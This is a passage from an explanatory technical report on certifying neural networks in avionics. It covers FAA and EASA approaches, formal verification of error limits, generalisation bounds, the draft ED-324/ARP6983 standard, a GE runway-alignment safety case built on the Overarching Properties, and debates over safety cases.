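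That classification assumes that pilots notice bad advice. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warns that people may trust such systems too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. If RCL gives good advice on 999 flights out of 1,000, a pilot may have stopped checking by the time it gives bad advice. Bad advice about cruise altitude would usually waste some fuel, but the assumption that pilots will notice would be much harder to defend if the advice were about avoiding a mountain.

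### What Collins and the FAA agreed

When a project raises a question that existing guidance doesn't answer, the FAA can settle it with the applicant in an issue paper. Collins began with a white paper, which covered:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, tools and settings
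- test results for accuracy, reliability and the other criteria for the advisory function

Ford said that the work with the FAA took more than a year. It ended with an approved issue paper that sets out the means of compliance for several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that applicants can certify new machine-learning algorithms under existing processes if they supply enough supporting data. The agreement makes that plausible for low-risk advice, but Collins must still show that equipment containing the network complies. Collins has an interest in a favourable account, and one of Bezzecchi's two co-authors works there.

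Level D made the task easier, because Collins didn't have to find a substitute for the low-level requirements and structural coverage that DO-178C adds at level C.

The FAA gave the network no relief for being only one component of a larger piece of software, and EASA takes the same position. An applicant can't use the fact that the rest of the system is conventional to justify less evidence for a network than its assigned level requires. This doesn't necessarily rule out protecting an untrusted controller with a trusted monitor, but the controller would still have to meet all the requirements of its own, lower level.

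### Proving an error limit in every cell

Tests measure a network's error only at the tested inputs. Clavière (2025), of Collins Aerospace, presents a way to limit the error everywhere in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*. The method suits networks with a few inputs that each have a known range, and Collins demonstrated it on an avionics function. It works as follows:

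1. Divide the input space into cells.
2. For each cell, state that the network's error stays below a chosen limit at every point inside it.
3. Try to prove this with a verifier that calculates bounds on the output, as many tools did for the ACAS Xu networks.
4. Where the proof fails, obtain more data, divide the cell into smaller ones and try again.

The verifier can calculate what the network will do between two data points, but the engineers also need to know the correct answer there. One way is to use a known property of the function. Suppose that the best altitude always falls as the aircraft gets heavier. If it is 37,400 feet at 60 tonnes and 36,800 feet at 62 tonnes, it must lie between those values for every weight in between. The largest possible error in a cell is then

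max(N_high − f_low, f_high − N_low)

where f_low and f_high are the limits on the correct altitude, and N_low and N_high are the verifier's limits on the network's output. With a permitted error of 500 feet and invented figures, the calculation might go like this:

| Weight (tonnes) | Correct altitude (feet) | Network's output (feet) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 62 | 36,800 to 37,400 | 36,700 to 37,500 | 700 feet |
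| 60 to 61 | 37,100 to 37,400 | 37,050 to 37,450 | 350 feet |
| 61 to 62 | 36,800 to 37,100 | 36,750 to 37,150 | 350 feet |

The proof fails for the whole cell but succeeds for both halves, even though the network is the same in each row. Smaller cells help because both the correct altitude and the network's output vary less within them.

The result depends on the assumption that the correct altitude falls as weight increases. If it rose somewhere between 60 and 61 tonnes, the proof would not detect it. Engineers would have to justify the assumption from the physics or from the conventional algorithm.

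A sudden jump in the correct answer causes a different problem. Suppose the conventional algorithm recommends only permitted flight levels and switches from 37,000 to 35,000 feet at 66 tonnes. The network's output changes continuously, so it must pass through the altitudes in between. Its error near 66 tonnes must therefore reach at least 1,000 feet, however small the cells are. Engineers could train the network on the altitude before rounding and let ordinary code choose the flight level. They could also accept either flight level near the switch, but that changes the requirement, and they would have to show that both are safe.

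### Why this needs few inputs

As with the rounded ACAS Xu networks, ten divisions per input give 10ⁿ cells for n inputs. A verifier that checked 1,000 cells per second would need:

| Inputs | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 second |
| 5 | 100,000 | 100 seconds |
| 10 | 10 billion | 116 days |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | About 3 billion years |

Computing the correct answers also takes time. A grid that divides each of five inputs into ten intervals has 11⁵, or about 161,000, points. If the conventional algorithm needed one second per point, it would run for about 45 hours. Clavière's method therefore chooses new cells to keep the amount of new data small.

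Dividing only the cells where a proof fails reduces the work, but not enough for 20 inputs. Splitting each input range in two gives about a million cells, which the verifier could check in 17 minutes. Suppose it proves 99 per cent of them, and the engineers halve every input range in the rest. The next round has 11 billion cells and takes 127 days. If 1 per cent fail again, the round after that takes about 3,650 years. Halving only the input that matters most in each cell would save much of this work if a few inputs had most of the effect, but little if all 20 had a similar effect. A network that takes a camera image has far more than 20 inputs.

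The operational design domain can be hard to describe even when a network has few inputs. Engineers commonly take the range of each input in the training data and allow every combination, as *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* explains. This includes some combinations that can't occur. An airliner can't be at its maximum take-off weight with empty fuel tanks, for example, because its structure can't carry that much payload. An error that a verifier finds for such a combination doesn't mean much for certification. But a faulty fuel gauge could still send the network one of these combinations, so an applicant who excludes them from the proof should also have ordinary software that rejects them in flight.

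EASA and Collins studied the use of formal methods for learning assurance in a joint project called ForMuLA. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, cites it in connection with showing that a network has no unintended functions. She describes two kinds of requirement for surrogate models, which are networks that replace a slower calculation. Partial monotonicity would, for example, stop the recommended altitude from rising with weight. Local stability requires the output to stay between a lower limit l and an upper limit u throughout a region Ω around a given input. The verifier has to show that

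max over Z in Ω of max(f(Z) − u, l − f(Z)) ≤ 0

where f is the network. Suppose that the network recommends 37,000 feet at 61 tonnes, and that the limits are 36,500 and 37,500 feet for weights within 5 per cent of that. If its output ranges from 36,600 to 37,350 feet, the left-hand side is −100. The requirement is met with 100 feet to spare.

Engineers can check these requirements without knowing the correct answer at every point, so the requirements are useful when there is no conventional algorithm to compare with. They are also weaker, because a network that always gave the same answer would satisfy them, just as it would pass the robustness test for TaxiNet.

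### Learning assurance

Learning assurance applies development assurance to data and training. It aims to produce a network that meets its requirements and performs well on inputs it wasn't trained on. Aviation Today (2021) reported on EASA's first guidance, which covered systems that assist people. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's programme manager for AI, who describes a move from traditional assurance "towards an assurance on the learning".

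Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They go down one side from requirements to code, then up the other side, testing the code, the system and finally the aircraft. Learning assurance adds another V for the data and the training, which makes a W. The main steps are:

1. Define what the network must do and in which conditions.
2. Collect and check the data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
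3. Train the network and verify it on data it hasn't seen.
4. Convert it into the version that will run on the aircraft.
5. Verify that version, integrate it into the system and apply the usual software and hardware standards.

The W came from two joint reports by EASA and Daedalean, a company that was developing neural networks for aircraft. According to Future Transport News, Daedalean and the FAA then tried it on a system that finds runways for landing. Their FAA study, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021), tested whether the process could satisfy the intent of the FAA's certification process. The system spotted a runway almost 5 kilometres away that was not in its training data. This is encouraging, but one new runway is too few to estimate how often the system would miss others.

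Data partly replace the requirements used in conventional software, so EASA expects applicants to set requirements for the data and check that the data meet them. The data must be complete, accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the intended conditions. For a function such as RCL, the conventional algorithm can label as many examples as engineers have time to compute, but labelling runway images usually requires someone to determine where the runway is in each one.

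Applicants must also be able to trace each version of the network to the data and training run that produced it. This still doesn't link requirements to individual weights, but it helps engineers find errors. If RCL gave poor advice at 76 tonnes, an engineer could check whether the data included enough heavy aircraft or whether the labels were wrong. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post on EASA's latest concept paper, explains that the agency treats the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. Even when engineers can't identify the rule that produced an output, they can check whether the applicant had covered the conditions in which it occurred.

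EASA also asks for explainability, which depends on the user. Engineers and investigators need technical information about how the network behaves, while pilots need something short enough to use in flight, such as the weight and wind used to recommend an altitude. Explanations may help a pilot notice a wrong input, but they don't prove that the network responds correctly when its inputs are right.

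### Generalisation bounds

A network generalises if it performs about as well on new inputs as on its training data. EASA asks applicants for a quantified bound on the difference. One common method uses a separate test set of m independent examples. Suppose the network gives an unacceptable answer on a measured share r of them. With confidence 1 − η, the true share is at most

r + √(ln(1/η)/(2m))

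With 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the added term is 1.2 percentage points. If RCL were wrong by more than 500 feet in 1 per cent of the tests, the engineers could claim that the true rate of such errors is at most 2.2 per cent.

The formula assumes that nobody used the test set to choose the network. If developers train 20 networks and keep the one with the best test result, that result may be partly luck. Allowing for 20 candidates replaces ln(1/η) with ln(20/η), and the added term rises to 1.7 points. An authority can't tell from the final network whether this happened, so it has to know how the team used its data.

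Other bounds use the training data themselves and add a larger allowance for all the networks that training could have produced. A network with 13,000 weights of 32 bits, like those in ACAS Xu, has at most 2^416,000 possible versions. Replacing ln(1/η) with ln(2^416,000/η) makes the added term 380 percentage points with 10,000 examples, so the bound is uninformative. Reducing the term to 1 point would take about 1.4 billion examples. More refined theories give better bounds, but a separate test set usually needs far fewer examples.

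Like the conformal bound for TaxiNet, these bounds are averages and can hide errors on rare flights, such as very heavy ones. Clavière's cell-by-cell proof also covers rare flights, if the engineers have the correct answers. EASA's MLEAP research project looked for practical methods in this area, studying generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and the robustness of networks.

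### The network on the aircraft

All of this evidence concerns the trained network, and the version on the aircraft may behave differently. EASA requires engineers to document the conversion and show that it doesn't degrade the behaviour. Suppose the verifier has proved an error of no more than 450 feet, and the aircraft's computer stores the recommended altitude in 8 bits over a range from 0 to 45,000 feet. Neighbouring values are then 176 feet apart, so rounding can add up to 88 feet, and the error could reach 538 feet, above the permitted 500. Rounding the network's weights would add further error.

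Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the draft international standard places this check between the training process and the ordinary software and hardware standards. Its drafters concluded that engineers cannot verify the match by examining pieces of hardware or software separately, so they must assess it after putting the pieces together. If the processor or development tools later change, engineers must determine which evidence to produce again.

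Freezing the network keeps the match from changing in service. Ford described Collins's approach as "Same input, same output every time." That lets engineers reproduce and investigate an error, but it doesn't make errors less likely. At the same conference, Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, an air-taxi developer, hoped for a way to update trained networks periodically without full recertification, which he thinks regulators and industry have yet to define. Joby uses machine learning for obstacle detection, terrain awareness and navigation without GPS. It uses conventional methods for the rest of its autonomy software, including the part that flies the aircraft.

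### Europe writes the rules first

EASA began with general guidance and is turning it into regulation. It grades applications by how much they leave to people, on a scale separate from design assurance levels A to E. At AI Level 1, the system assists a person who makes the decision, so RCL would be Level 1. At Level 2, the system can act automatically under human oversight, such as a learned altitude hold monitored by a pilot. At Level 3, the system acts with little or no human involvement during operation.

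EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025, partly to meet its obligations under the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* explains that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and supervised and unsupervised learning (in which the program looks for patterns in unlabelled data). Reinforcement learning was to follow. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

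On 3 June 2026 EASA released a draft of its next concept paper and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge instead of learning from examples. A concept paper explores possible requirements and doesn't bind anyone, so adding reinforcement learning doesn't yet create a route to approval.

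According to mefby's summary, the draft would also allow a lower assurance level for a system that makes operations safer overall. EASA would lower it by at most one level, and not for the most catastrophic failures. Certification traditionally considers the harm a system can cause but not the accidents it might prevent, and this change would correct that imbalance. However, applicants would have to estimate the benefit before the system enters service, which is difficult. EASA suggests collecting data through "shadow operations", in which the system runs alongside normal operations.

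For Level 3, the draft includes an independent system that replaces a watchful human. It resembles the monitor in runtime assurance, and its designers would also have to make it detect danger in time and recover from it.

In the meantime EASA handles early applications individually, using special conditions based on its concept papers. It will initially accept only networks that are trained offline by supervised learning and include no level A or B items. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

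### The FAA starts from cases

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general guidance. It applies existing processes unless they are clearly inadequate, and it wants applicants to begin with frozen networks in low-risk functions. Jon Damush, head of the avionics company uAvionix, pointed out that US regulations repeatedly use the phrase "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator", which leaves room for new methods.

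Early cases give the FAA something concrete to evaluate, but other applicants can't easily tell what it will ask of them. Bezzecchi and colleagues want both the FAA and EASA to publish more detailed papers on common uses, and warn that applicants may have to do the work twice if Europe and the United States don't agree. The two approaches differ less in practice than it sounds, since EASA also decides its early cases one at a time, though its applicants at least start from a public list of objectives.

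In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model that applicants should turn into requirements. The last column shows what each might mean for a cruise-altitude network.

| Characteristic | FAA's meaning | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | Within 300 feet on the reference data |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | A suggestion inside the domain, no suggestion outside it |
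| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | An average of no more than 200 feet on new flights |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | 95 per cent confidence in the stated error |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | No more than 50 feet for a change of 100 kilograms |
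| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid input values | Examples at every combination of weight and temperature band |

The FAA defines unintended behaviour more narrowly than usual, counting an output as unintended only when the input is outside the operational design domain. A dangerous recommendation inside the domain would therefore count as an error, and an average error could hide it. An applicant could address this by setting a limit on the worst error in the domain. For small networks, the cell-by-cell proof can establish that the limit holds.

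### A joint standard, and the dispute over process

Since 2019 a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, has been working on a standard that both authorities could accept, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to the committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue applies to networks trained offline by supervised learning, at levels C and D, on crewed and uncrewed aircraft and in air traffic management. If the safety assessment assigns a higher level, the applicant can't use the standard. The first issue also doesn't cover information security or human factors.

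The committee left reinforcement learning for the second issue. In August 2025 it was working through about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot. It planned another ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026, but warned that the schedule could change. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that there was no agreement on guidance for levels A and B.

The draft introduces the machine-learning constituent, a group of one or more trained models and the data processing they need, which engineers treat as one unit for assurance. The Air Current places it between a system, such as navigation, and an individual piece of hardware or software. Grouping the models with their data processing matters because an error in the code that scales a network's inputs can be as dangerous as a bad weight in the network. If that code sends RCL the aircraft's weight in pounds when the network expects kilograms,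 even a perfect network will give bad advice.

The FAA wants evidence about the deployed network, and complains that the draft concentrates on how developers produce it. Networks lack the service record of conventional software, so an authority has less reason to assume that a careful team has produced a good one. A team could follow every step and still deploy a network with a large error at 76 tonnes.

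The committee replies that its approach is also performance-based. The draft requires developers to verify the trained network and the deployed version as well as the data. Interpreting many measurements of the product also requires process evidence, as the example of 20 candidate networks showed. A cell-by-cell proof depends much less on process, because it holds regardless of how carefully the network was trained, as long as the network, the verifier and the reference answers are the right ones.

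The FAA has also funded work on an approach, based on Overarching Properties, for functions that could cause a catastrophe. Paul and colleagues apply this approach to a runway alignment system.

### What the limits mean for learned controllers

The positions differ in what they cover:

| Source | Learning methods | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's initial acceptance policy | Offline supervised | No level A or B items |
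| EASA's 2025 proposal | Supervised and unsupervised | AI Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA's 2026 draft concept paper | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds AI Level 3 |
| Draft ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Offline supervised | Levels C and D |
| FAA | Frozen models first | Starts with low-risk functions |

How a network was trained mainly affects the evidence available besides formal verification. One can object to excluding reinforcement learning because, once a network is frozen, its training method can't be determined from its weights and verifiers such as Marabou work the same way regardless. But engineers can measure a cruise-altitude network's error in feet, because each training example includes the correct altitude. An altitude hold trained by reinforcement learning has no list of correct elevator commands, so engineers have to evaluate it over whole flights and repeat them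 for every new version.

The data requirements would also have to change to cover the simulator, because the policy generates its examples there. mefby's summary mentions training scenarios alongside data, which suggests that EASA is moving in this direction. The reward function would need validation too. The FAA's case-by-case approach doesn't avoid the problem, because its first characteristic, precision, compares a model's outputs with expected outputs that reinforcement learning doesn't supply.

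Developers could train a policy by reinforcement learning, then train a second network to copy it by supervised learning. The second network might meet a rule that allows only supervised learning. But its labels would come from a policy that nobody had assured, so an accurate copy would reproduce that policy's mistakes. An authority that took the requirement for correct labels seriously would ask for evidence about the original policy.

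Copying is more promising when the original is a conventional controller that engineers trust but that runs too slowly for the aircraft's computer. Suppose it commands a vertical speed of −kx when the aircraft is x feet from its selected height, and a cell-by-cell proof shows that the network's command is always within ε of this. If the aircraft follows the commands exactly, then

x′ = −kx + e, with |e| ≤ ε

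so the aircraft ends up no more than ε/k from the selected height. With k = 0.1 per second and ε = 2 feet per second, that is 20 feet, which leaves 30 feet of the 50-foot band for turbulence and other errors. The proof about single outputs has become a guarantee about the closed loop, because engineers already understood the controller that the network copies. Such a network would fit the draft standard's limit to supervised learning, but the applicant could use the standard only if the altitude hold needed no more than level C.

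## A runway alignment system at the highest criticality, and safety arguments from properties

The draft joint standard stops at level C, so an applicant with a level A network needs another way to argue that it is safe. In July 2026, Paul and colleagues at GE Aerospace and GE Vernova published a report for the FAA that tries out one such way. Their example is a hypothetical system that lines an aircraft up with the runway centre line after touchdown. They assumed that it was level A to make the exercise demanding. Nobody has certified the system, and the report does not represent FAA policy. As with TaxiNet, the networks only estimate where the aircraft is, and a conventional autopilot steers.

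The team picked this example from four candidates by scoring them against weighted criteria. The complexity of the AI and the prospects for publication had a weight of 9, safety criticality had a weight of 1, and existing verification evidence had a weight of 0. The study is therefore much more a test of how to construct a safety argument than of any particular network.

### Three cameras, but images from one

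The design has cameras on the nose, the left wing and the right wing. Each camera feeds its own perception subsystem, with an input filter and a trained network. The filter should reject images unlike those in the training data. The network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its heading relative to the line. A flight management system uses the three pairs of estimates to choose a correction, which the autopilot carries out. The design has two versions, and a human can override the autopilot in only one of them.

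The team used networks and images that other researchers had already published. The images come from a flight simulator and show one runway from a camera on the right wing, so the study has no data for the other two cameras. The original developers cropped each image, turned it grey and shrank it to 8 by 16 pixels. They trained four small networks on one lighting condition each and a fifth on all 179,327 training images. The table shows each network's loss on separate test images. The loss combines the squared errors in distance and heading, so lower is better.

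| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on all the data did better at night than the one trained only on night data, but its loss at night was still four to six times its loss by day. An authority cannot tell from either figure how far off the line the aircraft might be. If the loss is a sum of squared errors in metres and degrees, 15.7 could mean a typical position error of 4 metres with no heading error, or a typical heading error of 4 degrees with no position error.

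### Working down from the hazards

A functional hazard assessment lists what a system does, then asks what would happen if it stopped doing it or did it wrongly without anyone noticing. Paul and colleagues started with the whole system and worked down to a single network. They rated all of these failures as catastrophic:

| Where | Failure | How it happens or what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No lateral steering | The aircraft can't land safely |
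| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | The aircraft can't land safely |
| All perception subsystems | No correction data | The flight management system can't work out where the runway is |
| All perception subsystems | Misleading correction data | The flight management system chooses a wrong path |
| One network | Robustness failure | Ordinary noise, tilt or stretching that the training images lacked causes a wrong estimate |
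| One network | Unfamiliar input | A changed sensor or processor alters the images, the filter rejects them, and the network gives no estimate |

Paul and colleagues say that the list isn't exhaustive. A network can work exactly as its developers intended and still misjudge a normal image that it has never seen. In the list, they sensibly count this error as a failure if it could contribute to a failure higher up in the system.

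They then wrote example requirements. The perception subsystem must compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centre line, and the network must do so whenever it receives a filtered image. Since nobody can write a requirement for an individual weight, the lowest-level requirement is that the training data include every known variation that could affect the output in the expected operating conditions, except inputs deliberately designed to cause errors.

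These examples would need a lot of work before an authority could use them. None of them limits the error, so a network could compute an angle that was wrong by 20 degrees and still meet the requirement to compute one. None mentions the sideways distance. The data requirement covers only known variations, so a team could meet it and still miss the variation that causes an accident. Paul and colleagues call that requirement notional and leave its quality outside the scope of the study.

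The last requirement applies to the flight management system, which must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The protection this gives depends on the cycle length. An aircraft rolling at 40 metres per second, 2 degrees off the line, drifts sideways at 1.4 metres per second. It would drift 0.7 metres before the announcement at 20 cycles per second, but 14 metres at one cycle per second, which was the frame rate of the published images.

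After the announcement, a pilot could take over steering. In the version without a human, the system has only replaced misleading data with no data, and the hazard assessment rates both as catastrophic. The flight management system would then need another source of position good enough to finish the landing.

The rule also does nothing when the cameras agree on a wrong answer. If each network were wrong on one landing in 1,000 and the errors were independent, all three would be wrong together once in a billion landings. If a tenth of the errors came from something that affects all three cameras, such as glare on a wet runway, all three would be wrong together about once in 10,000 landings. Paul and colleagues chose redundancy as a simple illustration, and they list how to measure a network's failure probability as an open question.

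### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The safety argument uses the Overarching Properties, three properties meant to be sufficient for approving any product for use on an aircraft. An FAA-sponsored group from industry and government presented them in 2016 and published the current description in 2019. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, give the full definitions, which amount to the following:

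- **Intent:** the specification correctly and completely captures what the stakeholders want, including what regulations and the safety assessment demand.
- **Correctness:** the product meets its specification under foreseeable operating conditions, which include all known normal and abnormal conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the specification doesn't require has no unacceptable impact, meaning none that compromises the safety assessment.

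Intent corresponds roughly to what validation establishes, and correctness to what verification establishes. For the altitude hold, innocuity covers anything else the software might do, such as jerking the elevator at one combination of height and vertical speed. DO-178C relies on tracing and structural coverage to expose such behavior, but neither works on a network's weights.

The properties come with stated assumptions that the applicant doesn't have to justify. One is that stakeholders know enough to say what they want. That assumption is reasonable for an altitude band, but much less so for a function that interprets camera images.

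### What the three arguments require

Each GE argument consists of a claim that the network component has one of the properties, a reason to believe that claim, and a set of premises. Every premise needs its own evidence, but Paul and colleagues don't prescribe what kind. The table lists what the premises require, suitable evidence, and what the study contains.

| Property | What the applicant must show | Suitable evidence | In the study |
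|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements are correct and complete | Review against stakeholder needs and hazards | A few example requirements |
| Intent | Engineers can verify the requirements | A test or analysis with a pass mark for each | No pass marks |
| Intent | The development data suit the operating conditions and contain no incorrect or malicious samples | A description of the conditions and an audit of the data | Simulated images of one runway in four lighting conditions, no audit |
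| Intent | The network won't operate outside its intended scope | A tested input filter | A filter in the architecture, with no test results |
| Correctness | The training process met its requirements | Training records | Image counts, network layout and length of training |
| Correctness | The qualification data represent the operating conditions | A separate data set with a case for its coverage | Test images from the same simulator |
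| Correctness | The trained network meets its requirements | Results on the qualification data | Average losses |
| Correctness | The version on the aircraft meets them too | The same tests on the aircraft's computer | None |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the component | The assessment, with reasons to think it complete | Two examples at network level |
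| Innocuity | Requirements on the component or on the systems that use its output mitigate each one | A link from each failure to a requirement | One data requirement and one for the flight management system |

The study therefore doesn't establish any of the three properties for the alignment system, and doesn't claim to. It leaves assembling a full case until evidence is available.

The team wants the network's developers and the people who qualify it to use separate data, with neither group seeing the other's. Developers who know the qualification images may tune the network to them, and qualifiers who have seen the development images may judge the network by the wrong standard. The published test images would therefore be a poor qualification set, because they were released with the training images and anyone can download both.

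Innocuity was the hardest property to argue because nobody can point to the part of a network that no requirement calls for. Paul and colleagues therefore argue by contradiction. If some part of the component had an unacceptable impact, that impact would involve a failure condition. But the assessment has identified every failure condition, and a requirement mitigates each one, so there can be no such part. The logic is valid, but it depends heavily on the assessment having identified every failure condition, which the team accepts in a footnote is hard to prove for a real-world system.

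The reasoning also works only if the product meets the mitigating requirements, and the correctness argument has to show this for the component. An earlier GE study applied the properties to a level D network that monitors a backup battery. According to Daw and Holloway, the study established innocuity, but its data weren't representative enough to fully demonstrate intent and correctness. Under the argument above, the innocuity result is hard to accept unless the engineers had some other way to show that the mitigations worked.

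The arguments currently cover only networks trained by supervised learning, although Paul and colleagues think they could adapt them to other techniques. For a learned controller, the qualification data in the correctness argument would have to be whole landings flown by that controller, not separate images.

### One method for the network, another for the rest

In what the team calls hybrid certification, the applicant uses the Overarching Properties for the network and its input filter. The cameras, flight management system and autopilot don't need this new method. They can follow the established standards for software, hardware and systems, which lets engineers reuse decades of practice.

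The two methods have to be consistent where they meet. The camera unit shrinks the image, so that step has to be verified conventionally. For each of the 128 pixels in the small image, the published code averages the 16 brightest pixels in a block of the original. If the aircraft's software averaged the 32 brightest instead, a thin white line would look fainter, and the test results might no longer apply. Paul and colleagues therefore require identical processing in development, qualification and service.

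On the output side, the innocuity argument requires only that suitable requirements exist for the flight management system. Another team must then show that the system meets them. This moves much of the difficulty into conventional software, as runtime assurance does. Engineers know how to verify a program that compares three numbers, but they must first show that the comparison catches the dangerous errors.

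### Safety cases, and AMLAS for learned components

The three arguments are a form of safety case. The nuclear, railway and defence industries have used safety cases for decades, and developers of driverless cars have adopted them. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the heading estimate is within 2 degrees on dry runways by day". It breaks this into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly, and records the assumptions made.

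A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the argument. For the claim about heading, the evidence might be the 26,396 test images, and one assumption would be that simulated runways look enough like real ones. A possible defeater is that the simulator saved one image per second. If the developers divided the images at random, many test images would be nearly identical to training images, and the test would overstate how well the network handles new views. An engineer could resolve the doubt by checking how the developers divided the images, or by testing on new runs.

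*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides ready-made argument structures for systems with learned parts. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor and changes to the system over time. It also includes general templates for defeaters and for confidence in evidence.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is more specific about the work behind the argument. It has six stages, each of which produces evidence and a section of the safety case. For the alignment network they might look like this:

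1. Define the component's role and the system-level safety requirements that it has to support, such as staying on the runway.
2. Turn these into requirements for the network, for example a heading error below 2 degrees, with or without shadows on the runway.
3. Set requirements for the data and check that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Train the network and justify the choice of model and settings.
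5. Verify it with data that the developers haven't used, and with formal methods where these work.
6. Integrate it into the aircraft and check that the earlier assumptions still hold there.

Engineers go back to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem. The poor night results could lead them to collect more night images or to restrict the system to daylight. AMLAS would fill several of the gaps in the GE table, because engineers who follow it set measurable requirements and use separate verification data. It doesn't settle how much evidence is enough for level A.

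### Objections to arguing for safety

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) objects that the Overarching Properties are too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance until somebody refines them for machine learning. Daw and Holloway reply that the properties are deliberately general so they can cover technologies that existing standards don't. They list case studies, including a network that imitates a collision-avoidance table, for which engineers combined formal verification with in-flight safety nets. These examples show that engineers can build arguments from these properties, but a case study doesn't have to satisfy a certification authority. The GE team's ten or so premises are the kind of refinement the white paper asks for, though they are still general.

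Confirmation bias is a more serious problem. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, and that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather they look for ways it could be unsafe.

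Dialectical review is meant to make that search part of the safety case. Reviewers argue against the claims, and the case records each defeater and the answer to it. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) report in *ML meets aerospace* that applying the Overarching Properties exposed several defeaters in a system that recognises which lamp or other device is connected to an aircraft's computer. Driving the wrong kind of device as if it were a lamp could start a fire. Review of this kind helps most when the reviewers are independent and have enough time, but it can't expose a doubt that nobody thinks of.

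Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, makes the search for doubts more systematic. It allows only a few kinds of argument step and requires a justification for each. If an applicant splits a claim about all lighting into separate claims for morning, afternoon, overcast and night, Assurance 2.0 also requires a claim that these four cover everything. A reviewer checking that claim would notice that dusk and snow are missing. The goal is a case in which no remaining reasonable doubt would change the decision. Engineers may leave minor doubts open, but they must record them and explain why they are acceptable.

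Another objection is that a safety case doesn't establish how confident anyone should be in its conclusion. If an argument has ten independent premises and an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all ten hold is about 60 per cent. Several researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence, but Patrick Graydon and Holloway examined a dozen of these methods and found that they could give implausible answers. The premises are rarely independent, and the starting percentages are usually guesses.

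Bloomfield and Rushby first ask whether the reasoning is sound, then how strongly each piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. One measure is the ratio

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

If a good network would pass a test 99 per cent of the time and a bad one would pass it half the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 2 and is weak evidence that the network is good. If a bad network would pass only 1 per cent of the time, the ratio is 99. For the claim that the alignment network never makes a dangerous error by day, an average loss of 3.2 has a ratio close to 1, because a few dangerous errors among thousands of images would hardly change the average. These probabilities are judgements, but the assessor can question them one at a time.

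Those judgements take expertise and time, and the authority has to do most of the work. An assessor using a checklist confirms that the applicant has met each objective, but an assessor reviewing a safety case also has to decide whether the objectives were the right ones. The group behind the Overarching Properties spent much of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for judging whether a product has those properties, then dropped the plan when case studies exposed its weaknesses. Defenders of safety cases can fairly answer that a checklist also rests on an argument, which was made once for everyone when the checklist was written. Learned components lack the service record that supports this argument for conventional software, so somebody has to make the argument for them explicitly.

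Shared templates should reduce the work, because an assessor who has seen one case for a learned sensor can focus on what differs in the next. The GE team has also put its hazards and requirements into a machine-readable form, so software can assemble a case and link each requirement to the hazard it mitigates. The software can find a hazard that has no requirement, but an assessor still has to notice when a requirement has no error limit.

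## Driverless cars, and what failure-free operation can show

Driverless cars already have a service record that a safety case can draw on, unlike a new aircraft network. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Such cars rely heavily on trained networks, which nobody can yet prove correct. Crash statistics partly make up for the lack of proof because they describe how the whole closed loop performs in real traffic. This evidence is strong for common crashes but weak for very rare ones.

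### Waymo's record to June 2026

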